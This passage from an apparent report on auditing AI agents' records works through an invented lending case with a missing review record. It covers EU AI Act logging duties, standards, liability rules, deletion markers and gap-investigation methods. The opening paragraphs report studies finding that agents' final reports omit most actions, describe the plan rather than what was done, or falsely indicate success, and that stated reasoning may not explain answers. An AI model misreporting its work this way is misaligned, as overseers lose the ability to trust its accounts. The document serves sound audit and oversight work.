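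Agents also leave out most of what they did when they write a report at the end of a run, while its history is still available. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared final reports with logs in a collection of 5,851 real programming sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The reports referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the action log. The figures were similar whether or not a person later had to correct the agent's work.

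The one-in-eleven figure understates how informative the reports are, because the method matches each claim to at most one action, so a sentence about editing five files would count as one action. Summaries also normally leave things out, and that does not make them false. The researchers tried to measure false claims, but drew no conclusion about how often the reports were false because a language model accepted 66 of 99 sampled claims as supported by the log, while a human reader accepted only 36.

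The study's other main finding is more worrying for an audit. The further an agent's actions departed from its stated plan, the closer its report came to the plan, although reports in general did not resemble the plan more than the actions. If the lender's agent planned to obtain a review and then skipped it, its report might describe the plan instead of what it did. The study covers only programming agents, so this remains a risk to test for in credit decisions.

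*MCAIR* (2026) defines "agent completion unfaithfulness" as a final report that falsely indicates success when the recorded actions do not support it. A report can meet this definition even if the agent did not mean to deceive, but applying the definition requires a complete record of the actions. If the reviewer decided on A-2041 but the decision is missing from the log, a truthful report of the review would appear false.

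Even reasoning that an agent writes down during a run may not explain its answer. In one case in *Project Ariadne* (2026), the researchers forced an agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change. The changed premise had little influence on the agent's final answer, which was almost the same as before (similarity score 0.97). One case does not show how often this happens, although *Project Ariadne* describes it as a persistent failure.

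An agent's explanation can still help an investigator decide where to look. If the agent reports that the reviewer replied by email, the investigator can search the mail server. If the email exists, it would be the evidence for the review.

### Why inferred steps need a label

If the lender inferred from the refusal that someone must have reviewed A-2041, and added an ordinary-looking R6 to the log, coverage would rise from 87.5 to 100 percent. A later auditor might then cite R6 as proof that a review came before the refusal. That argument would be circular, because the lender derived R6 from the refusal.

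Signing the new record would not fix this. Nian and colleagues point out that a later signature protects a record only from the moment of signing and cannot show that it was accurate or unaltered before then.

The lender should therefore leave R6 marked as missing and store the reconstruction as a separate, dated entry labeled "inferred". The entry should state who made it, the records and method they used, any known error rate, and the assumptions they made. For A-2041, it might read: "A review is inferred from R7, assuming that the agent cannot refuse a referred application without one. The reviewer and their reasons are unknown." If someone later found that the agent could bypass the reviewer, they would know that this inference no longer held.

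## What do laws and standards require of the record?

A rule can require a company to make and keep records, to protect them from alteration, or to have one for every relevant event. The lender could keep seven well-protected records of A-2041 for years and still have no R6. Laws on AI decisions usually require records, but few expressly require protection from alteration, and almost none requires completeness in terms an auditor could test.

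### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on AI. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, so it would cover an EU lender's scoring system. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under those laws. Under the Act, a system's provider develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while its deployer uses it. A lender that built its own system would be both.

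Article 12 concerns the system's design. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the provision, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so the lender has no required list to follow. Logs of biometric identification must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

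Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires (copy of Article 19 published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm).

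Whether the lender has broken these articles therefore depends on why R6 is missing:

| Why R6 is missing | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The software cannot record reviews | Possible breach of Article 12, if reviews are relevant to monitoring the system |
| The software can record reviews but lost this one before writing it | No clear breach, because the system has the ability and there is no log entry to keep |
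| The lender deleted R6 after two months | Breach of the six-month minimum, unless other law required or allowed the deletion |
| The lender deleted R6 after seven months | Lawful if seven months was long enough for the system's purpose |

The second row is the weak point. Article 12 requires that a system be able to log events, and Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs that the system has generated. A regulator could still argue that a system which regularly loses reviews does not really enable anyone to monitor it. That argument would be strong against a log like the one Jing tested, which lost nearly a third of its records with eight simultaneous writers, but much weaker against a single loss.

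### What Article 12 does not require

Kamimura's longer list of requirements under Article 12 contains errors, some of which also appear in other descriptions of the Act. Kamimura's VAP draft also overstates what Merkle proofs can show.

| Claim about Article 12 | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| It requires tamper-evident storage | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) contain no such requirement |
| It requires logs to be kept for at least six months | This duty is in Articles 19 and 26(6), and other law can change the period |
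| It requires the logging of human intervention and overrides, with names | Article 12 requires the identity of human verifiers only for remote biometric identification |
| It became enforceable on 2 August 2026 | That was the original date, which the EU has since postponed |

Kamimura may have had the right date when he wrote his draft, which is from July 2026, because the EU's official journal published the postponement only on 24 July. The other three claims were wrong under the original text too, because the amendment did not change the wording of these articles.

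Tamper-evident storage is good practice, but Article 12 does not expressly require it, even if a vendor sells it as a legal duty. A regulator might still reasonably expect some protection for logs, because the article intends them to help identify risks and a log that anyone can edit is a poor tool for that. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to have appropriate cybersecurity. But this is an interpretation, and restricted access and a backup might satisfy it without hash chains.

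### When the duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2026, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to the preamble, the dates were postponed mainly because technical standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies.

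Many existing systems will remain outside these duties even after those dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market or in service only if its design later changes significantly. If the lender introduced its credit system in 2026 and did not change its design, it would have no duty under Article 12 to make the system capable of logging reviews, even in 2030. The amending regulation extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

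The exemption could make it important to decide what counts as a significant change. Dai and colleagues found that the same harness could omit far more steps with one language model than with another, so replacing the model could affect the record even if it may look like a routine update. Whether a replacement would end the exemption probably depends on how much it changed the system.

Annex I products may also get lighter rules. The amendments, copied in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let the European Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 where product-safety law already gives at least the same protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify when this applies. For machinery, the Commission must instead add AI requirements, including those on keeping logs, to the separate law on machines.

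### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A missing review record would not be a serious incident in itself. If the lender's system had refused people because of their ethnic origin, that could be a serious incident, and the lender would need its records to find out what had happened.

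The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives these outer limits:

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

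The first report may be incomplete, which matters when investigators are still looking for a lost record. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A lender that wanted to replace its scoring model after an incident, for example, would need to inform them first. This rule protects some evidence, but the article does not expressly require the provider to preserve its logs. The six-month minimum retention period would more clearly protect a log that was about to expire.

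Sources disagree about when Article 73 begins to apply. The Future of Life Institute gives 2 August 2026, while the Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the postponed dates of December 2027 and August 2028. The central bank's dates look like the better guide in practice, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and most of the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. Article 111(2) also exempts systems that enter service before the postponed dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The EU postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it may have been formally in force since August 2026 with almost nothing to apply to.

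Companies also lack final guidance on the article. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September. Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the EU had changed the dates.

A new power lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for part of the Act, order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. The power covers systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Financial supervisors generally remain responsible for financial institutions' systems. Such an order could stop a company from deleting R6, but it could not supply a record that the harness never wrote.

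### Standards for AI logs

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. If a provider follows a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its official journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show compliance another way.

prEN 18229-1 is the draft European standard on logging, written by the joint AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight together, which suits a case like A-2041, where the missing log entry is also the evidence of human oversight. The prefix "prEN" marks it as a draft, so following it gives no presumption of compliance.

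ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is still in preparation. Kamimura listed it in July 2026 as a draft international standard, the version on which national standards bodies vote. ISO's public summary describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. An information model could help an auditor by giving two lenders a common name for a review, which OpenTelemetry's conventions do not currently provide. The summary mentions no method for finding unrecorded events. An international standard creates the EU presumption only if the EU adopts it for that purpose.

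*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that the standards drafts it examined in September 2026 describe what a system should record or make possible, but not which records would settle a particular claim. A lender could follow such a standard carefully and still not know whether its log would prove that a person reviewed every referred application.

#### The audit fields in AIMS

A working group of the IETF is drafting rules on how AI agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls the draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims-00, by the short name AIMS. It requires audit records to cover at least seven items:

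- the agent's authenticated identity
- the user or system on whose behalf it acts, if there is one
- the tool or resource it wants to use
- the action it requests and whether the request was allowed
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any security check or risk level that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission or other corrective step, with its cause

These fields would preserve much of the chain of responsibility that an auditor loses without R6. They omit the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. In the credit case, a record could show that the agent requested and received permission to refuse an application, but not which application. If the correlation identifier was also missing, nobody could match the permission to A-2041.

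AIMS also distinguishes confirmation from authorization. Suppose the reviewer clicks "refuse" in a window that the lender's agent controls, and the harness logs the click. Under AIMS, the click alone does not authorize the refusal, and the confirmation has to be tied to a permission from the authorization server. That rule would give the lender a second place to look if the harness lost its record.

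Unlike Article 12, AIMS expressly requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but this requirement applies only to software that claims to follow the draft. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that AIMS is a work in progress and creates no legal duty. The draft also aims for records from which someone can reconstruct an agent's behaviour, but it gives auditors no test for whether any records are missing.

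### A control for logging failures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a more practical approach in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies use the catalogue to protect their systems, and private companies may adopt it. Control AU-5 deals with failures of the logging process, including software errors, broken capture mechanisms and full storage. The organisation must do two things:

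1. alert named staff or roles within a period that it has chosen
2. take further actions that it has also chosen in advance

Optional additions include a warning before storage fills up, immediate alerts for specified failures, a switch to a backup logging system, and a full or partial shutdown when logging fails. The lender could use such a shutdown to block refusals whenever its harness cannot write a review record.

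AU-5 comes closer to requiring complete records than the AI Act's logging articles do, because it requires a response when records may be going missing. If an alert came at 14:00 and the repair at 14:20, an auditor would know which applications to examine. But the organisation decides how to respond, and NIST's examples include overwriting the oldest records and ceasing to generate new ones. A company could therefore follow the control with a planned response that creates a gap.

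The control also depends on the software detecting a failure, such as the error caused by a full disk. When SWE-agent leaves a refused reply out of its saved record, its logging code is working as written, so there is no failure to report. The same is true when a lender's software has no code for recording reviews.

| Rule | Are records required? | Must they be protected from alteration? | Must every relevant event have one? |
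|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | The system must be able to make them | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Yes, usually for at least six months | Not expressly, but early deletion can be a breach | No, they cover only logs the system generated |
| AIMS draft | Yes, with seven minimum items | Yes | It has no test for missing events |
| NIST AU-5 | It assumes that other controls require them | No, a separate control covers this | Partly, through alerts when logging fails |

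### Missing evidence under EU product liability law

Courts may have to decide a case with incomplete records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, changes who bears the risk when a person claims that a defective product harmed them. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

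The directive expressly treats software, including AI software, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It provides compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A refused loan is a purely financial loss, so the directive would not help the applicant in A-2041. It could cover a crash like the one in Key Largo if the crash happened in the EU and involved a car sold after the starting date.

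Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over relevant evidence "at its disposal", but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with trade secrets protected. If the defendant does not, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The claimant does not have to prove that the defendant hid the evidence on purpose. The defendant can still rebut the presumption, for example with other test data.

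The result depends heavily on why the evidence is missing:

| Situation after a crash | Likely effect under the directive |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer has the log and does not disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
| The car lacks a logging function that safety law requires | The court can presume a defect because the car breaks a mandatory safety rule |
| The car had the function, but the crash destroyed the record | No automatic presumption |
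| No law required the record and nobody made one | No automatic presumption |

The second row follows from a separate presumption that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's preamble expressly includes products without the means of logging that EU or national law requires. Some high-risk AI products that cannot log events at all, and so breach Article 12 of the AI Act, might therefore also be presumed defective.

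In the last two rows, the court must still presume the defect or its connection with the harm if technical complexity makes that point excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This rule helps claimants who may be unable to explain a complex system. The missing record does not count as evidence of a defect under this rule, so the claimant still needs some evidence from elsewhere.

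Tesla's collision snapshot shows how difficult the words "at its disposal" could be to apply. Tesla said for years that it did not have the file, which was on its servers. A court applying the directive would probably have treated the file as at Tesla's disposal, even if its staff had searched honestly and not found it. Otherwise, a manufacturer could benefit from indexing its archive badly.

### Lost evidence in US courts

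Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence in federal civil cases. It applies only if four conditions hold:

1. The party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable.
2. The information has been lost.
3. The loss happened because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
4. Further requests for evidence cannot restore or replace it.

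If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as allowing the jury to hear evidence about the loss. The judge may impose the harshest measures only after finding that the party that lost the information intended to deprive its opponent of it. These measures are presuming that the information was unfavourable to that party, telling the jury that it may or must presume this, and deciding the case against that party because of the loss.

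Suppose A-2041 led to a lawsuit in a US federal court. If routine deletion removed R6 before anyone had reason to expect a dispute, the rule would not apply. If the applicant's lawyer wrote to the lender before the deletion and the lender forgot to switch it off, the judge could act to cure the harm, but could not tell the jury to assume that R6 would have shown that nobody reviewed the file, because even serious carelessness is not enough for that instruction. If the authorization server had a full copy of the reviewer's decision, the lender could replace the lost record and the rule would give no remedy.

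The rule also does not cover records that were never created. This gives companies an incentive to log nothing, since a company that logs its reviews and loses some of the logs may face sanctions. Duties to create records, such as Article 12, reduce that incentive. So does any rule that makes the company prove what it did, because a lack of evidence would then hurt the company's own case.

The EU directive is harsher than Rule 37(e) on a company that withholds evidence, because the directive's presumption of a defect does not depend on intent. Rule 37(e) is more specific about destroyed evidence. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs eventually recovered the snapshot, so it would not count as lost under Rule 37(e), although the search took them years.

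### Complete logs and data protection

A lender that recorded everything and kept it forever to comply with these rules would probably break data protection law. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. People can also ask organisations to erase their data in some circumstances. The amending regulation confirms that the AI Act generally leaves the GDPR unaffected. The six-month minimum for logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

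There is a good case for deleting records. The longer a record is kept, the more chances a thief or a curious employee has to read about the applicant's finances. This could harm any applicant, while only a few will ever dispute a decision. Employers can also use detailed logs to monitor how quickly their reviewers work.

The case for keeping records is that the applicant may need them more than the lender does. Suppose the lender refuses a loan on 10 January 2028 and deletes the logs six months later, on 10 July. In September, the applicant learns that a neighbour with the same finances got a loan. Minimisation has protected her privacy, but it has also weakened her claim by removing the evidence she needs to challenge the refusal.

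The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where an organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. Once a dispute is likely, the lender can therefore suspend deletion for the records of A-2041 without keeping everyone else's. Before there is a dispute, it has to choose a retention period it can justify. It can also keep some parts of a record longer than others. The fact that a reviewer decided at 15:12 may be worth keeping for years, while the bureau's full reply may not be.

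### Deletion markers

Lawful deletion creates a problem for gap detection, because an auditor who finds no R6 cannot tell whether the lender erased it on schedule or never had it. A deletion marker solves this. It is a record stating that another record existed and that someone removed its content under a named rule. *aiAuthZ*, with its separate fingerprint for sensitive content, is one design that allows this. A version for the lender could work as follows:

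1. When the reviewer decides, the software generates a long random value *s* and computes the fingerprint *c* = *H*(*s* ‖ *content*).
2. It puts *c* into the hash chain with the record's number, type and time. It stores *s* and the content separately.
3. When the retention period ends, it erases *s* and the content, including any backup copies.
4. It adds a deletion marker to the log with the number of the erased record, the date, the retention rule and the person or program that carried out the deletion.

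The chain still verifies because *c* has not changed. The random value *s* protects one-word decisions, which are otherwise easy to guess from their hashes. If *s* has 128 random bits, testing one guess after *s* is erased means trying up to 2¹²⁸ values, which is not feasible.

The auditor can then interpret what remains:

| What the auditor finds | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Record 6 is missing and there is no marker | A gap that needs investigation |
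| A marker shows deletion after seven months under the lender's normal rule | Routine deletion |
| A marker shows deletion after two months | Early deletion, which needs a legal reason |
| A marker shows deletion a week after the applicant complained | Possible destruction of evidence |
| There is no number 6, no marker and no sign of a review | The marker system cannot help |

A marker is only a statement by whoever wrote it, so a dishonest lender could skip the review, wait seven months and add a marker for a review record that never existed. A checkpoint held by an outsider makes this harder. If a checkpoint from before the deletion covers the original entry with its value *c*, the auditor can confirm that the log had an entry in that position. The auditor still cannot confirm that the entry described a real review, because its content is gone. It is therefore safer to check for completeness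 before the content expires and to keep the results.

The marker may be personal data if the lender can connect its number to an applicant, so it needs a retention period too. When that period ends, the lender could replace the markers with one entry for the whole range, such as "records 1 to 80,000 deleted under the seven-month rule". That entry would not identify any applicant, but it would hide any gap in the range. If the lender had only 79,999 of those records when it began deleting them, the entry should give that number and identify the missing record.

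## How is a gap flagged and investigated in an audit?

When a check finds that R6 is missing, the software can write a gap flag, an entry that marks a suspected gap for investigation. If the flag contained only "record missing", the investigator would have to repeat the check, and some evidence might expire in the meantime. There seems to be no standard for what a flag should contain or how to investigate one, but an auditor can build a workable procedure from advice on auditing AI agents and from practice in financial auditing, securities reporting and incident investigation.

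### The contents of a gap flag

Suppose the lender refused A-2041 on 9 March 2026 and a check raised a flag the next morning. A useful flag would look like this:

| Field | Entry for A-2041 |
|---|---|
| Last record before the gap | R5, referral to a reviewer, 13:12 |
| First record after the gap | R7, refusal, 15:13 |
| Expected event | Decision by a human reviewer |
| Rule that fired | R7 lists R6 as its parent, but the log has no R6 |
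| Decisions affected | A-2041, with a search for similar cases under way |
| Other sources and their expiry dates | Office door log, 23 March; mail system log, 8 April; authorization server log, 9 March 2027 |

R5 and R7 limit the search to about two hours. The rule matters because a dangling parent link, for example, is much stronger evidence of a gap than an unusual order of steps.

The list of affected decisions is an early clue to the cause. If every referred application since a software update on 2 March has the same gap, the update probably broke the logging.

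Investigators most need the expiry dates when several agents or companies took part. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that planning and deliberation in such cases are spread across many agents and hand-offs, so no single log holds the full reasoning behind a decision. A flag that named only the log with the gap would direct the investigator to a log already known to lack the missing record.

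The flag should label the review an "expected event", not a "skipped review", because the check can't show whether the reviewer skipped the case or the record was lost from the log.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The US securities industry's Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) flags broken chains every trading day. It is a central database of orders in US shares and options, which regulators use to follow an order from firm to firm. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, run it under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

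Suppose a broker sends a customer's order to a trading firm. The broker reports to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) that it routed the order, and the trading firm reports that it accepted it. Both reports contain linkage keys, which are shared values such as an identifier for the routed order, and CAT uses them to join the reports. If CAT can't find a matching acceptance, it marks the broker's report as unlinked. It also looks for acceptances that have no matching route.

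The appendix to the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026) breaks the industry's errors down by trading day:

| Error rate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Late | Reports that arrived after the deadline |
| Rejection | Reports that CAT refused because of faults in the data |
| Intrafirm | Events that do not link to others from the same firm |
| Interfirm sent | Routed orders with no matching report from the receiving firm |
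| Interfirm received | Accepted orders with no matching report from the sending firm |
| Exchange | Orders that do not match an exchange's records |
| Trade | Executions that do not match a trade report |

Most categories have an initial and an adjusted rate, and the table also gives an overall rate. Separate rates are more useful than a single total because a firm with many intrafirm errors probably has a fault in its own software, while interfirm errors may be the other firm's fault. In 2020, when CAT began linking orders between firms, A-Team Insight's *The next CAT deadline is here and the error rate is high* reported that FINRA had suggested error rates below 5 percent at submission and below 2 percent after correction. Staff still had to contact the other firm to settle some failed matches.

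Fixed deadlines determine when a late record counts as missing. Firms have to repair errors by T+3, three trading days after the event, and FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail* lists missing this deadline among the compliance problems FINRA finds. The final linkage of each order's history is due at 8 a.m. on T+5. According to the National Law Review, the SEC dropped a requirement that the exchanges and FINRA produce interim linkages by 9 p.m. on T+1, but regulators can still request them when they need them sooner.

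CAT also produces false alarms. The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Transaction Known Issues List* includes a fault that marks an order as unlinked when the sender's timestamp falls on a weekend and the receiver's on the next business day. Another fault keeps displaying some linkage errors after they have been resolved. In both cases the firms' records are sound and the checking software is wrong, so an investigator should consider whether a flag comes from a fault in the check or in the log.

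The system can also miss gaps. If neither the Boston nor the Chicago firm reports the hand-off, the system has no unlinked event to flag. FINRA expects firms to correct inaccurate data even when CAT hasn't sent them an error message, so a firm can't treat a lack of flags as proof that its reports are complete.

The main dispute about CAT is now its cost. In an order of 27 March, the SEC (2026) approved a cost-saving amendment that the system's operators had filed in December 2025. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reports that some of the savings come from deleting older data. An investigator with a question about a four-year-old order may therefore have to rely on the firms' own records. CAT was still operating in April 2026, when the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) announced a new fee of $0.000001 per executed equivalent share ($1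 per million).

### How many flags are real?

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if gaps are rare. Suppose the lender checks 10,000 decisions, 1 percent of which have a gap. The check detects 95 percent of the gaps and wrongly flags 2 percent of the complete chains:

- Real gaps flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Complete chains flagged: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198
- Total flags: 95 + 198 = 293

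Only 95 of the 293 flags, or about 32 percent, are real, and the check misses five gaps. In general, if *g* is the share of decisions with a gap, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

*gd* / (*gd* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

The next table changes one rate at a time.

| Decisions with a gap | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags per 10,000 | Share of flags that are real |
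|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 2% | 293 | 32% |
| 1% | 99% | 2% | 297 | 33% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.5% | about 145 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 209 | 5% |

Better detection hardly changes the share of flags that are real, but fewer false alarms double it. The last row shows that investigators at lenders with good logs would find one real gap in about 22 flags and might stop taking the flags seriously.

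False alarms also use up investigators' time. At half an hour per flag, the flags in the first row take 146.5 hours to investigate, 99 of them spent on complete chains. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to monitor firms. In the model, when people have to review the flagged cases and there are too few reviewers, the false positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. A partial investment in monitoring can then create a backlog without deterring violations.

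The lender could reduce its backlog by automatically rerunning the check after a day. If half of the 198 false alarms came from records that arrived a few hours late, the rerun would remove 99 of them, and 95 of the remaining 194 flags, or 49 percent, would be real. The lender should still preserve the other sources as soon as a flag is raised, because they could be deleted on schedule while the flag is in the queue.

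### From a flag to a finding

An investigator can investigate a flag in five steps: preserve the evidence, rule out innocent explanations, check independent records, establish the range of what could have happened, and report the findings. No standard prescribes this order, but there are practical reasons for it.

The investigator preserves the records first because every later step depends on them. For A-2041, they would suspend deletion in each source listed in the flag, starting with the door log, which expires on 23 March. They would then copy the surviving records and give a hash of each copy to someone outside the team that runs the agent. The lender can do this in its own systems, but it can do so in a supplier's systems only if it has secured the right in advance. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying agents require access to incident-relevant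 records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures.

The investigator can then check whether the record is late, lawfully deleted or misfiled. If the reviewers' program uploads its entries overnight, R6 may arrive the next morning. If the retention period has ended, the log should contain a deletion marker. A filter in the auditor's own export may have dropped the record, or it may exist under another application's number. These checks are quick, and each can close the inquiry without anyone questioning the reviewer.

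If R6 is still missing, the investigator compares the log with independent records in both directions. The lack of a record on the authorization server means little unless the server was working at the time. The investigator can check this by looking up reviews that the lender's log does contain from shortly before 13:12 and shortly after 15:13. If the server has those too, the lack of a record for A-2041 is much better evidence. If it doesn't, it was probably not recording that afternoon.

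Even when the missing step stays unknown, the investigator can often limit what it could have been. Three histories fit the surviving records of A-2041:

| What may have happened | Evidence that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| A reviewer refused the application | A complete authorization log with no decision |
| A reviewer approved it, and the agent refused it anyway | The same log, or the reviewer's own note of a refusal |
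| Nobody reviewed it | A decision on A-2041 in the authorization log |

The same reasoning gives limits for a group of cases. Suppose 150 of 10,000 referred applications have no review record, and the authorization server was down for 60 of them. For the other 90, the server has decisions for 30 and none for 60. At least 60 applications went without a review, and the number could be as high as 120 if none of the applications during the outage were reviewed. The lender can report that between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of referred applications had no review. Reporting this range is more honest than giving a single estimate, which would need an assumption about the 60 cases nobody can check.

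The report should state what the evidence leaves open. When an organisation acts on a claim before anyone has settled it, *Record Sufficiency* (2026) requires the record of that decision to state what it does not establish. The paper acknowledges that the idea is not new, and describes earlier evidence records that list both the claims they support and those they do not. If the lender chose to let the refusal stand, its report might say, "The records do not establish that anyone reviewed this application." Without that sentence, a later reader could take the closed inquiry as confirmation that someone had reviewed it.

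### One claim about emails, five states of the evidence

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses an invented case to show how the available records determine the verdict. A firm has an agent that summarises documents and sends them by email, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody could check this statement as worded, because it specifies no period, policy version or records.

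An auditor first rewrites the firm's statement as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, the firm's authorization server must issue a permission, called a grant, that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it excludes emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

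The auditor also decides in advance which records will settle the claim and who writes them. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass, logs deliveries. The possible verdicts are:

- *Contradicted*, if the records establish that at least one email in the period broke the policy.
- *Supported*, if the records show that the auditor has every email in the period and that each one complied.
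- *Undecidable* in all other cases, with the missing record named.

The case then puts the auditor in five different positions:

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | Three matching records of email tx-19 | This email complied |
| C | A delivery record for tx-23, but no grant in a complete server log | This email broke the policy, and the March claim is contradicted |
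| D | An entry for tx-31 that names no grant, and no server log for that hour | This email is undecidable |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | The fourth email is undecidable |

In state A, the settings show that the agent may email any address and that the firm has configured an approval step, but not what the agent sent in March or whether anyone approved it. Similarly, a lender's workflow diagram would not prove that a person had reviewed A-2041.

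State B is an example of good evidence. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway delivered it a second after that. All three records show the same recipient and attachment. But the finding covers only this email. To support the claim for the whole month, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

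In state C, the agent's chat window recorded that the user had confirmed the email, but the server had issued no grant for it. The confirmation does not count, because policy P-7 requires a grant and the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. The verdict does not establish whether the user wanted the email to go out, and they may well have.

State D also has no grant on record, but here the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be an error. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* treats the violation as undecidable and the lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping. This is fair to the firm, which may have followed its policy. If "undecidable" were the only finding, though, a firm that expected a bad verdict could benefit from losing the log. The separate finding makes someone responsible for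 the loss even when nobody can say what the log contained.

In state E, the agent's log passes every cryptographic check but lacks an email that the gateway delivered. The agent may have sent the email by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The identifier of the program that handed the email to the gateway would help the investigation, so the auditor recommends that the gateway record it in future.

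The overall result is "contradicted" because of tx-23, while tx-31 and the fourth email remain undecidable. So an audit can reach a firm verdict on the claim and still leave individual cases open. The records in this example are invented, and nobody has tested the method on a real deployment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes a test in which researchers plant known violations, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors wrongly report a violation or miss one.

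### Two standards from financial auditing

Financial auditors have long distinguished false entries from missing ones. ISA 315, the international auditing standard on identifying the risk of misstatements, separates occurrence (recorded events really happened) from completeness (all events that should have been recorded were). An auditor starts from the log to test occurrence and from outside evidence to test completeness.

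In the email case, an auditor who started from the agent's log in state E could match all three entries to the gateway's records and might stop there. The auditor would find the fourth email only by starting from the gateway's records. Similarly, an auditor could trace every recorded review at the lender to a real reviewer and never discover the refusals that had no review.

ISA 705 covers what an auditor writes when there is a problem with the accounts or the evidence is insufficient:

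| What the auditor found | Effect is material but limited | Effect is material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get sufficient evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

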